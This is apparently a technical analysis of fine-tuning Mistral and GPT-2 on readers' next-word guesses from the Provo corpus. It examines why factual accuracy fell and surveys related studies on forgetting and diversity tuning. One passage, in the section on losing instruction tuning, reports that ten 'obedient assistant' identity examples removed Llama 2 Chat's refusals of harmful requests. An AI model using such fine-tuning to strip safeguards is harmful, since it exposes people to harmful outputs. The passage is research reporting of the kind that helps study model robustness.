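|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| None, with one list of guesses shown in the prompt | not tested | 0.784 |
| True next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Readers' most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
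| All guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One half of the readers against the other | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the true next word made almost no difference to either model, as Ilia and Aziz had already found for GPT-2 when they trained only its last two layers. So the improvement from training on the readers' guesses did not come from adapting to the style and subjects of the passages. Including an example list of guesses in Mistral's prompt helped only slightly.

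Training on all the guesses reduced Mistral's TVD by 0.313, which is 85% of the distance to the human comparison of 0.443. The reduction is a slightly smaller share of the possible improvement, because a perfect model would score below the human comparison.

Most of this improvement came without varied answers in the training data. Training on only the readers' most common guess reduced Mistral's TVD by 0.249, or 80% of the full improvement. The share was about 90% for GPT-2, and the remaining difference of 0.006 is barely larger than the variation between seeds. Much of what the models learned was therefore which word readers favour. Groot and colleagues found that the gains from the most common guess came mostly in contexts where readers largely agreed, while training on all the guesses also helped in open-ended contexts.

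For Mistral, the difference between training on the most common guess and training on all the guesses was larger, at 0.064. Some of it could be due to the greater number of adjustments. But more training on a single answer per prompt would tend to make the model surer of that answer, which would not help where readers disagree. The variety of the guesses therefore probably explains much of the difference.

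The same training made Mistral's answers more varied and GPT-2's less varied. Graphs in the published paper show average entropy rising from 2.15 to 3.00 bits for Mistral and falling from about 3.3 to about 2.95 bits for GPT-2. The Mistral figures are identical to three decimals for all three seeds, so they probably come from a single run. An entropy of 2.15 bits is equivalent to choosing among four or five equally likely words, so Mistral's answers varied even before training, but their distribution overlapped with the readers' by only 19%.

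The fall in GPT-2's entropy fits Jacobs and Grobol's finding that pre-trained models give people's common answers too little probability. Their models also ranked these answers too low. When people completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a", their most common answer was "hive", but the largest model ranked "swarm" first. Training on people's answers can correct this ranking, while changing the temperature cannot.

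Collecting 40 answers per prompt is expensive, so Groot and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on random samples of 1, 2, 4, 16 and 32 answers per prompt. With 16 answers, the model matched human variability nearly as well as with 32 or the full set. For the roughly 1,900 training prompts, that would mean collecting about 31,000 answers instead of 77,000. They did not repeat the test on Mistral because of the computing required, and they did not check whether the number of answers affects accuracy.

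### The factual test

For the factual test, Groot and colleagues picked 55 questions on science, history and popular culture from WebQuestions, a public question set. They rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence and gave it to Mistral with the same instruction as in training. They sampled 40 answers to each and calculated the share that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
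|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 59.0% |
| True next word | 3.0% | 22.9% |
| All guesses | 4.1% | 12.7% |

GPT-2's improvement of 0.9 percentage points means little. It amounts to 20 more correct answers out of 2,200, and one question could account for all 20 by going from never right to right half the time. The GPT-2 comparison is fairer in one respect, because both training runs had about 360 adjustments. But GPT-2 was right only 3% of the time, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

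Mistral's accuracy fell by 46.3 points in total. Training on the true next word, with one answer per context, accounted for 36.1 points of the fall (78%), and training on all the guesses accounted for the other 10.2. Training on the true next word removed more than half of Mistral's accuracy but left its TVD almost unchanged, so most of the loss cannot simply be the result of a closer match to human variability.

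The split between 36.1 and 10.2 points is only a rough guide to causes. The researchers trained two copies of the same Mistral model separately, on different target words, instead of training one copy on the true next words and then adding variety. The two trainings may have reduced accuracy in different ways.

The passages may explain some of the drop in accuracy after training on true next words. By Luke and Christianson's counts, nouns make up about a quarter of the words in Provo, while determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns make up more than a third. Answers to factual questions are mostly nouns and names. In running text, the word after "The first country to invade poland in ww2 was" could easily be "the", and a model trained on such text may give that word without having lost the fact that the country was Germany. Groot and colleagues do not report the models' wrong answers,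 so readers cannot check whether this happened.

They also gave the models the original questions, which could show whether the loss extends beyond the trained instruction. But they published these results only as histograms of the hit rate per question, without averages.

### Whether variety caused the last ten points

Only 10.2 points of the accuracy loss, the difference between the two trained Mistral models, might be due to training on many answers. That is equivalent to five or six of the 55 questions going from always right to always wrong.

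The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each Mistral result. This measures variation between random seeds but not variation from the choice of questions, so it understates the uncertainty in the difference of 10.2 points. The standard deviation is also the same for the untrained model, whose results can differ between seeds only through the random draws.

The choice of questions may explain the 10.2-point gap, according to a rough calculation that assumes each model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.2 points, and the gap could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions, which should reduce the error. If five or six questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, and the gap would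 be 2.5 times as large. Results for each question are needed to determine which case is closer to the truth. The fall of 36.1 points is about four standard errors even if the results are independent, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

Training on all the guesses also took about 9,700 adjustments, compared with 240 for training on one answer per context. Those 240 adjustments came with a 36-point loss, so another 9,400 could plausibly account for 10 more points, whether or not the answers varied.

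The missing accuracy figure for the model trained on the most common guess would help separate these explanations, because that model was adjusted about as many times as the one trained on true next words. If its accuracy were also close to 23%, the extra drop in accuracy would have to come from the variety of the answers or from the additional training. An accuracy close to 13% would suggest that learning people's preferred words is enough to cause the drop. The comparison also has practical value, because the model trained on the most common guess already achieved most of the improvement in TVD.

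The scoring may have exaggerated the loss. Luke and Christianson converted all letters to lower case when they compared guesses with the passages. If Groot and colleagues trained on lower-case guesses, Mistral may have learned to write "germany", which doesn't exactly match "Germany". Groot and colleagues don't say whether the scoring was case-sensitive. Anyone with the saved answers could check by rescoring them with capitals ignored. The misspelt reference answer "Devastor" matters less. It can lower each model's score by at most 1.8 points, and it affects the differences between models only if some produce the misspelling more often than others.

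All these results are for sampled accuracy. Groot and colleagues do not report greedy accuracy, so readers cannot tell from their figures how often "mitochondrion" was still Mistral's most probable answer after training. Entropy was higher on the Provo contexts, so the correct answers may often still have ranked first but with lower probability.

Nobody asked the Provo students the 55 questions either. They would surely have got some wrong, and a model meant to imitate them should too. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* even suggests making models unlearn facts that most readers don't know, so that they predict reading behaviour better. But that would require choosing which facts to remove, whereas Mistral's accuracy fell as a side effect of training on unrelated passages. Without human results for these questions, we can't tell whether Mistral's accuracy was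 closer to the students' before training (59%) or after it (12.7%).

Groot and colleagues call the results of their factual test preliminary and say they cannot rule out "other confounders in the data or optimisation process". In their list of limitations, however, they say more firmly that they observed a trade-off. The work began as a project in a master's course at the University of Amsterdam, and they used only two small models because they had limited computing resources.

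As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication, though the researchers have released their code. The most useful missing run would take little compute. It would repeat Mistral's training on the most common guesses, about 240 training steps, and then test the model on the same 55 questions.

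## Why accuracy can fall and how to find the cause

A model tuned on people's answers can become less accurate because it learns their mistakes, or because training on open-ended prompts changes how it answers factual questions. The multi-label loss determines how much accuracy the model must lose to match people who make mistakes. Any further drop is a side effect of training, and the remedy depends on its cause.

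### What a perfect match implies

Suppose 60% of people answer a factual question correctly and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of q and the wrong one the rest, the multi-label loss is

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The loss there is 0.67 with natural logarithms, compared with 1.23 at q = 0.95. Training on this question would therefore lower a model's sampled accuracy from 95% to 60%. Its greedy accuracy would stay at 100% because the correct answer would still rank first.

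If everyone answers a question correctly, the loss is lowest at q = 1, so a model that matches people perfectly is also perfectly accurate. But if only 40% of people know the answer and the rest all give the same wrong one, a model that matches them perfectly is correct 40% of the time when sampled and never correct with greedy decoding.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Transcendence*. If each training answer comes from an expert chosen at random, a perfectly trained model sampled at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best expert, because its distribution is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature turns this average into a majority vote, which can beat every expert if they make different mistakes. The researchers tested this on human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached about 1500 at a temperature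 of 0.001. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less diverse training data.

### How far accuracy can fall below people's

A model that matches people imperfectly can be less accurate than they are, but TVD limits the difference. Let C be the set of accepted answers to a question. People's accuracy is p(C), the total share who gave an accepted answer, and the model's sampled accuracy is q(C). Then

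p(C) − q(C) = Σ [p(w) − q(w)] over w in C ≤ Σ [p(w) − q(w)] over all w with p(w) > q(w) = TVD(p, q)

The second sum is at least as large as the first because it includes every positive difference and no negative ones. It equals the TVD because both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size, and TVD is half of the two together. This gives the bound:

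sampled accuracy ≥ human accuracy − TVD

For example, if 90% of people answer a question correctly and the model's TVD from them is 0.15, the model is right in at least 75% of its draws. It would be right in exactly 75% only if the full 0.15 were probability moved from the correct answer to wrong ones. The bound also holds for averages over a set of questions.

Greedy accuracy has a similar guarantee. If the most common human answer leads the next by more than twice the TVD, it is also the model's most likely answer. With a 60/40 split, the lead is 0.2, so any TVD below 0.1 is enough.

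The training loss can also bound how far the model's sampled accuracy falls below people's. By Pinsker's inequality, TVD is at most √(KL/2), with natural logarithms. KL is the loss minus the entropy of people's answers, so if that difference averages 0.02 on some factual questions, the average TVD there is at most 0.1 and the model's sampled accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below people's.

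These bounds apply only to the questions on which the evaluator has measured TVD or the loss, so a low TVD on the Provo passages guarantees nothing about questions on cells or wars. Suppose the Provo students would have answered 80% of Groot and colleagues' 55 questions correctly. Mistral was right in 12.7% of its draws after multi-label fine-tuning, so its TVD from the students on those questions would be at least 0.67, compared with 0.50 on the test passages. Fine-tuning would then have made Mistral both less accurate and worse at imitating the students on facts they knew.

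None of those 55 questions was in the training data. Even if they had been, the multi-label loss would have favored the correct answer for facts that nearly everyone knows. A fall in accuracy on such facts must therefore be a side effect of training on other prompts.

### How training on one prompt changes another

Consider a toy model with one open-ended prompt and one factual prompt. Each has two possible answers, and the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on both. That probability depends on s, the difference between the scores of the two answers:

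q = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the model has only one sharpness setting, s, shared by both prompts. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to s = 2.94. On the open-ended prompt, people split 60/40 in favor of the model's top answer. Training on their answers lowers s to 0.41 and the probability of the top answer to 0.60. Because the factual prompt shares the setting, the probability of its correct answer also drops to 0.60, even though nobody trained the model on a wrong answer to it.

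Adding the factual prompt to the training data helps only partly. With equal training on both prompts, the combined loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q) − log q = −1.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.80, so the model is less accurate than before on the factual prompt and still overconfident on the open-ended one. A 9:1 ratio of factual to open-ended training would raise q to 0.96, which restores accuracy but leaves the model almost exactly as overconfident on the open-ended prompt as it was at the start.

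If the model can tell the prompts apart and has a separate setting for each, the conflict disappears. It can give the top answer a probability of 0.60 on the open-ended prompt and nearly 1 on the factual one.

Real models are somewhere in between. Mistral can surely distinguish a news sentence from a statement about cells, but its training did little to encourage different levels of certainty, because readers rarely agreed and every prompt had the same instruction.

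### General flattening

The toy model's loss of accuracy is an example of general flattening, in which the model becomes less certain on all prompts, including those with one answer. Sampled accuracy falls, while greedy accuracy changes little. In the toy model, a temperature of about 0.14 would raise the probability of the most likely answer on both prompts from 0.60 back to 0.95, which would restore accuracy but remove the variety.

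Flattening can spread beyond the training prompts. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) trained models to choose more evenly on some tasks, and the models also chose more evenly on tasks they had not seen. The unseen tasks had many valid answers, so this result alone does not show that the models became less certain about facts.

Flattening can happen even when each prompt has only one answer. Suppose ten contexts look alike to a model, and the next word is "are" in six of them and "can" in four. The model's best prediction is 0.6 for "are" and 0.4 for "can", just as if ten people had completed a single context. Training on true next words, which are hard to predict, could therefore flatten an overconfident model too. Measuring the entropy of Mistral's answers to factual questions after this training would show whether that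 happened.

Training for variety can leave factual knowledge largely intact. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ordinary cross-entropy with TOFU, a training objective that gave more diverse outputs. Accuracy was about the same with both on ARC and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. But multiple-choice tests usually take the model's highest-scoring option as its answer, and flattening the probabilities does not change which option that is. These tests can rule out a large loss of knowledge, but they are weak evidence about accuracy when answers are sampled.

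Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy without flattening. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) wanted models' answers to vary more when wrong, so that software could detect errors by comparing several sampled answers. They trained three instruction-tuned models on either one answer per question or several paraphrases of the correct answer. They scored one answer per question at a temperature of 0.05, which is almost greedy. The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

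| Model | Untuned | One answer | Several paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 69.3% | 55.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 48.0% | 51.8% |

Accuracy fell in all three models, and it fell at least as much after training on one answer as after training on several. The temperature was close to zero, so on some questions the correct answer must have stopped being the model's most likely answer. On two other question sets, the models trained on paraphrases scored within three points of the untuned models.

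The accuracies are all consistent with a test of 400 questions, which would give each a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between the two trained Mistral models is negligible. The result is only indirect evidence about human variability, because the paraphrases all had the same meaning, but it does show why an evaluator needs a one-label control run.

### A habit of continuing text

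A model can learn to produce the kind of output it saw in training even when a prompt calls for something else. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) calls this format specialization. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model mT5 XXL to decide whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they also tested it on two sets of factual questions, with one worked example in each prompt. As the model improved at the training task, its accuracy on the questions dropped drastically, and it increasingly answered them with "True" or "False". One of the sets was WebQuestions, the source of Groot and colleagues' 55 items.

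The habit appeared at the very start of training, which fits Mistral's loss of 36 points after only about 240 updates on true next words. However, *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning* used a much more rigid output format than next-word prediction. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar behaviour mainly when researchers trained models to classify text and then asked them to generate it, and the effect seemed weaker in other settings.

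Mistral's corresponding habit would be to continue a sentence as a writer might, instead of naming the answer. Suppose that before training, the model completes "The first country to invade poland in ww2 was" with "Germany" 80% of the time and "Russia" 20% of the time. After training on running text, it gives "the" a probability of 0.70, "Germany" 0.24 and "Russia" 0.06. Sampled accuracy has fallen from 80% to 24%, and greedy accuracy from 100% to zero. Lowering the temperature would reduce sampled accuracy further, because it favors "the". But "Germany" still has 80% of the probability that the model gives to countries, so training has not made the correct country less likely relative to the wrong one.

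An evaluator can check for this by reading the wrong answers, letting the model write several more words, or comparing probabilities only among answers of the right kind. Asking the question without the trained instruction should also restore accuracy, unless the habit has spread to other prompts.

Fine-tuning can also improve recall. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on documents stating new facts, and its recall of old facts at first rose slightly. The documents had made the model favor answers over other continuations, which helped when it already ranked the correct answer above the alternatives. Training on Provo's ordinary prose could plausibly have had the opposite effect.

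### Forgetting stored facts

New facts learned in fine-tuning can also cause wrong answers by interfering with facts the model learned in pre-training. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this by separating the effect of learning new facts from the effect of learning to answer questions. They used questions on four relations, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is written in. To find out what a model already knew, they asked it each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen examples in each prompt. They called a fact known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right.

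The models were trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested on other known facts. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the unknown facts. It did not fall this way when the model was trained only on known facts. Two larger models, with about 7 and 8 billion weights, ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

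Accuracy fell more on facts that the small model knew less reliably. On facts it had sometimes answered correctly, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. A test of only very familiar facts may therefore understate the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall in accuracy. The model might learn to answer regardless of whether it has the relevant knowledge, it might run out of capacity, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these explanations, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

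With a million places whose names resembled real ones, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers instead, it never fell by more than 4 points, even though the model learned just as many new facts. This suggests that neither capacity nor a general habit of answering is the main cause, since either should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. With 10,000 places, making the names gradually more like real ones increased the fall from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

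A simple model of memory explains why similarity matters. Each subject has an internal representation k, and each answer has an output direction u. When training teaches the model answer a for new subject j, the score of any answer y for old subject h changes by approximately

Δs = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two places have similar representations. A random identifier's representation overlaps much less with Milan's, so teaching the model that the identifier is in Greece barely changes the score of "Greece" for Milan.

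Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one pass and save a copy. They then train on all the facts with a KL penalty that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the copy's. The table compares this with other methods on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none included | 95.8% |
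| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Same, with LoRA at rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Same, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without it. Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, prevented most forgetting because the model learned hardly any new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights helped only a little. LoRA also helped only a little, so using an adapter is not enough to protect stored facts.

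Self-distillation and attention-only training also limited the loss of accuracy on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. They ended 1.7 and 0.9 points below the highest accuracy reached in any run, compared with 7.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty is harder to apply in multi-label fine-tuning, because that training is supposed to change the output distribution on open-ended prompts.

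Interference of this kind probably does not explain most of Mistral's loss of accuracy. The Provo passages were not chosen to teach new facts, and Mistral lost 36 points in 240 updates, while accuracy in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments began to fall only after one or two passes of about 1,000 updates each. This comparison is rough because the training methods and learning rates differed. Interference could more easily have contributed to the loss of accuracy in the multi-label run, which took about 9,700 updates.

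### Facts that are hidden but not lost

A model may answer a question wrongly without having lost the fact. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

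To see what the model still knew, the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The training half did not contain the answers to the test half, so the model could answer those questions only if it had kept the knowledge from before. Even when this retraining came after all the training on the new people, the model answered about 96% of the test questions correctly.

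Palit and colleagues explain how training can hide facts a model has already learned. If many new prompts resemble each other and their answers come from one part of the vocabulary, training moves the model's internal representations in a common direction, towards those answers. Old facts with answers elsewhere in the vocabulary become inaccessible, although the differences between their representations remain.

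Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained model, on facts about invented people. The model stopped recalling many old facts before it had learned more than a few of the new ones. Recall of the old facts recovered as training continued, then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The study tested only one pre-trained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in several ways.

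The Provo training is similar in that all its prompts share an instruction and many of its answers are common words. A shift towards those words could have stopped the model from answering "mitochondrion" and "Germany" without erasing its knowledge of them. Testing this on Mistral would take little compute. A rank-8 adapter changes each weight matrix in at most eight directions, so a researcher could remove the largest and measure both accuracy and TVD again.

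Zheng and colleagues' recovery test would also work, but it needs more than 55 questions. The evaluator should retrain the original model in the same way, because training on the question format may raise its accuracy too.

### People's mistakes

The Provo data contain no factual questions, but training on students' guesses might still lead a model to answer as a student would, mistakes included. If so, its errors should resemble students' errors. For example, it might confuse "mitochondrion" with "nucleus", but it should answer "the" only if students do.

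Some of the accuracy that a model loses in this way may have been unrealistic. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reports that most participants simulated by newer GPT models gave exactly correct answers about obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium (660 °C), but earlier GPT models did not seem to do this. The paper calls this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suggests that training for truthfulness may have caused it.

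We can only tell whether accuracy fell because the model is imitating people by asking people the same questions. If the model's accuracy is close to theirs and it gives each wrong answer about as often as they do, it is imitating them. If it is much less accurate than they are, the bound shows that it does not match them, so something else must be wrong.

### Losing what instruction tuning added

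Further training can quickly undo what a model learned in instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat for ten passes on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests to which it did not give a harmful answer, fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on refusals to ten other harmful requests raised the score to about 99%. The ten identity examples had evidently stopped the model from refusing without removing most of its ability to refuse.

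In the same way, Mistral could have lost its tendency to answer questions directly. This would cause some of the same symptoms as a habit of continuing text, but it would also affect other tasks, such as following a requested format. Accuracy would also move towards what the pre-trained Mistral model achieves with a few worked examples. GPT-2 had no instruction tuning to lose, and its accuracy did not fall, but that is only weak evidence for this cause because its accuracy was already almost zero.

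Briefly training the model on general instructions, without any of the tested facts, can help to identify this cause. If accuracy recovers, the model had not lost the facts. Restoring the assistant behaviour may also make the model's answers less varied, so the evaluator should measure TVD again.

### Tests to separate the causes

Several causes can act together, so one test may recover only part of the lost accuracy. Greedy decoding and a lower temperature require no further training and should come first, followed by the ordinary question format. The majority-label control can come last because it takes a full training run.

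| Cause | Expected sign | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| General flattening | Sampled accuracy falls, but greedy accuracy holds | Lower the temperature: accuracy should recover. If variety caused the flattening, the majority-label control should lose less |
| Habit of continuing text | Wrong answers are ordinary next words, such as "the" | Use the ordinary question format: accuracy should recover if the habit depends on the trained instruction. Greedy decoding should not help |
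| Forgetting of stored facts | Greedy accuracy falls in both formats, and wrong answers are of the right kind | Retrain briefly on other known facts: accuracy recovers if the facts were hidden and stays low if they are lost |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Wrong answers are the ones people give, in similar proportions | Ask people the same questions. Greedy decoding should be wrong mainly where the most common human answer is wrong |
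| Loss of what instruction tuning added | The model also gets worse at other assistant tasks | Use the ordinary question format: accuracy should stay low, then recover after brief training on general instructions |

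## Accuracy of other models tuned towards human behaviour

Mistral lost most of its accuracy on factual questions through multi-label fine-tuning, but several other models tuned towards human behaviour or more varied answers lost little or nothing in tests of general ability. The best documented of these were tuned from pre-trained models and scored about as well after tuning as before, though still well below instruction-tuned versions of the same models. None of the studies reports how often the model answered a factual question correctly when sampled repeatedly, so we can't tell directly from them whether Mistral's loss was unusual.

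### Early tests with reading times and random choices

In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) tuned GPT-2 models to predict how long people look at each word in a text. People tend to look longer at surprising words, and the method measures this with surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives a word. A word with a probability of 1/4, for example, has a surprisal of 2 bits. A linear regression predicts each reading time from the word's surprisal, overall frequency and length, and training adjusts the language model to reduce the regression's error. The reading times come from three eye-tracking collections, one of which covers the Provo passages.

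The tuned models generally predicted reading times better, but they became worse language models. Their perplexity rose, meaning they gave lower probabilities to the words of held-out text. They were slightly less accurate on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant. Their output also tended to be more repetitive. After the largest model was trained on Provo, the share of distinct words in its output fell from 85% to 69%.

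The training objective makes such damage easy. Suppose three words have surprisals of 2, 4 and 6 bits. If training doubles them to 4, 8 and 12, halving the regression coefficient gives exactly the same predicted reading times. But the average surprisal rises from 4 to 8 bits, so perplexity, which is 2 to the power of that average, rises from 16 to 256. To limit such changes, Kiegeland and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. Stronger penalties reduced both the rise in perplexity and the improvement in predicting reading times.

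The multi-label loss does not have this weakness, because it is lowest only when the model's probabilities match people's. The main tests of the GPT-2 models also include no factual questions, so they show that fitting human data can damage a model but are weak evidence about factual accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B to choose more evenly among valid options, and found no such damage. Their loss has the same form as the multi-label loss, except that the weights come from a distribution they chose. When the prompt asks for a random number between 1 and 10, each number has a weight of 0.1. For first names, they sampled 200 names from American birth records.

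Before training, Gemma and Llama picked the number five more than 60% of the time, and neither they nor Mistral produced all ten numbers in 1,000 draws. Training on this task raised the entropy of the answers to about 3.3 bits for all three models, from 1.7 for Gemma, 1.5 for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The maximum for ten numbers is 3.32 bits.

The researchers then trained the models on six kinds of choice, including names, fruits and dates, and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that a language model grades. They report "minimal differences" from the untuned models and show the scores in a graph. MT-Bench covers writing and reasoning, so the tuning is unlikely to have damaged the models broadly. But a model could forget some facts, or assign less probability to correct answers, and still score about as well.

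Like Groot and colleagues' experiment, this one used a low-rank adapter to train an instruction-tuned Mistral with 7 billion weights on several answers per prompt. But Zhang and colleagues made at most 50 updates, and most of their prompts explicitly asked for a random choice. The model could therefore learn to vary its answers when a prompt asked for randomness without changing its other answers.

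### How Spectrum Tuning works

Sorensen and colleagues trained on a much broader set of tasks. They built over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, and kept some sources back for testing. Many of the tasks record one person's survey answers or ratings. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as haikus, or random draws, such as flips of a biased coin. Each training example describes the task and then gives several outputs, along with any inputs they depend on, such as survey questions.

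The method, Spectrum Tuning, shuffles the outputs and trains the model to predict them one after another. For a description z, inputs x and outputs y, the loss for one example is

L = −Σⱼ log q(yⱼ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

The loss covers only the outputs and their end markers, so the model does not learn to write survey questions. One example in five omits the description. In those examples, the loss also excludes the first output, because the model has little to base that prediction on. Training makes only one pass through the data, since repeated passes could make the model memorise particular outputs.

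Coin flips illustrate what the model can learn from this format. Suppose the coin is described as biased, and all biases are equally common in the training data. The best predicted probability of heads is 0.5 for the first flip and (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, so after eight heads in ten flips it is 0.75. Similarly, the first prediction for a survey answer should resemble the spread of answers in the population, and later ones should move towards the views of the person whose answers the model has seen.

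The descriptions also indicate how much the model's outputs should vary. For example, answers should vary widely when the prompt asks for a random country, but not when it asks a quiz question. Provo's single shared instruction gave Mistral no information about how much to vary its outputs.

The training data also include questions with one correct answer. About 1,000 of the 38,800 training examples ask the model to answer clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and a few dozen ask it to solve school mathematics problems. Spectrum Tuning therefore rewards the model for some correct answers, which may help it stay accurate. Its results cannot show how the same model would perform if trained only on tasks with varied answers.

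### Distribution matching and general ability

Sorensen and colleagues compared three versions of each model: pre-trained, spectrum-tuned from the pre-trained version, and instruction-tuned by the original developer. They used seven data sets that were not in the training data, including an international opinion survey and draws from an urn. For each question, they calculated the probability the model gave to each valid answer, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution.

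The instruction-tuned version was further from the target than the pre-trained one in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama's predictions of draws from the urn. The researchers suggest that rewards push a model towards its highest-scoring answer, and that most instruction tuning concentrates on tasks with a single right answer. Spectrum Tuning moved the pre-trained models closer to the target in ten comparisons and further from it in one, with no significant difference in the other ten.

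The rescaling makes the pre-trained models look better than they are, because they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% there. Anyone sampling from a pre-trained model would have to discard about half of its answers.

The table shows the average divergence across the seven data sets, where lower is better, and the scores on five ability tests, where higher is better. MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain difficult exam-style questions, and BBH tests reasoning. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions.

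| Model and version | Divergence | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, pre-trained | 0.083 | 44.8% | 25.0% | 72.7% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, spectrum-tuned | 0.066 | 45.8% | 25.7% | 73.8% | 51.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.263 | 59.2% | 37.7% | 82.1% | 61.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 14B, pre-trained | 0.075 | 55.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% | 52.9% | 72.6% |
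| Qwen3 14B, spectrum-tuned | 0.073 | 58.4% | 33.9% | 78.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.273 | 68.4% | 41.1% | 77.0% | 55.3% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained | 0.090 | 36.0% | 20.8% | 63.1% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, spectrum-tuned | 0.068 | 35.8% | 24.6% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.150 | 48.1% | 31.5% | 72.2% | 55.1% | 79.3% |

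Spectrum Tuning caused no general loss of ability compared with the pre-trained models. On the four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the spectrum-tuned models scored higher in seven comparisons and lower in five, with an average gain of 0.4 percentage points. The instruction-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on average than the spectrum-tuned ones on the same tests, and 10 to 13 points higher on MMLU-Pro. No version of any model both matched the target distributions closely and was as accurate as an instruction-tuned model.

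The largest fall was 4.7 points, for Qwen on GPQA. This fall could be due to chance. The GPQA scores are all consistent with a test of 448 questions, which would give the difference a standard error of about 3.2 points if the two results were independent. GPQA is also a poor test for the other two models because they started near the 25% expected from random guessing among its four options, so it could not show a loss of accuracy. MMLU-Pro is more informative because its questions have up to ten options and all three models scored far above chance.

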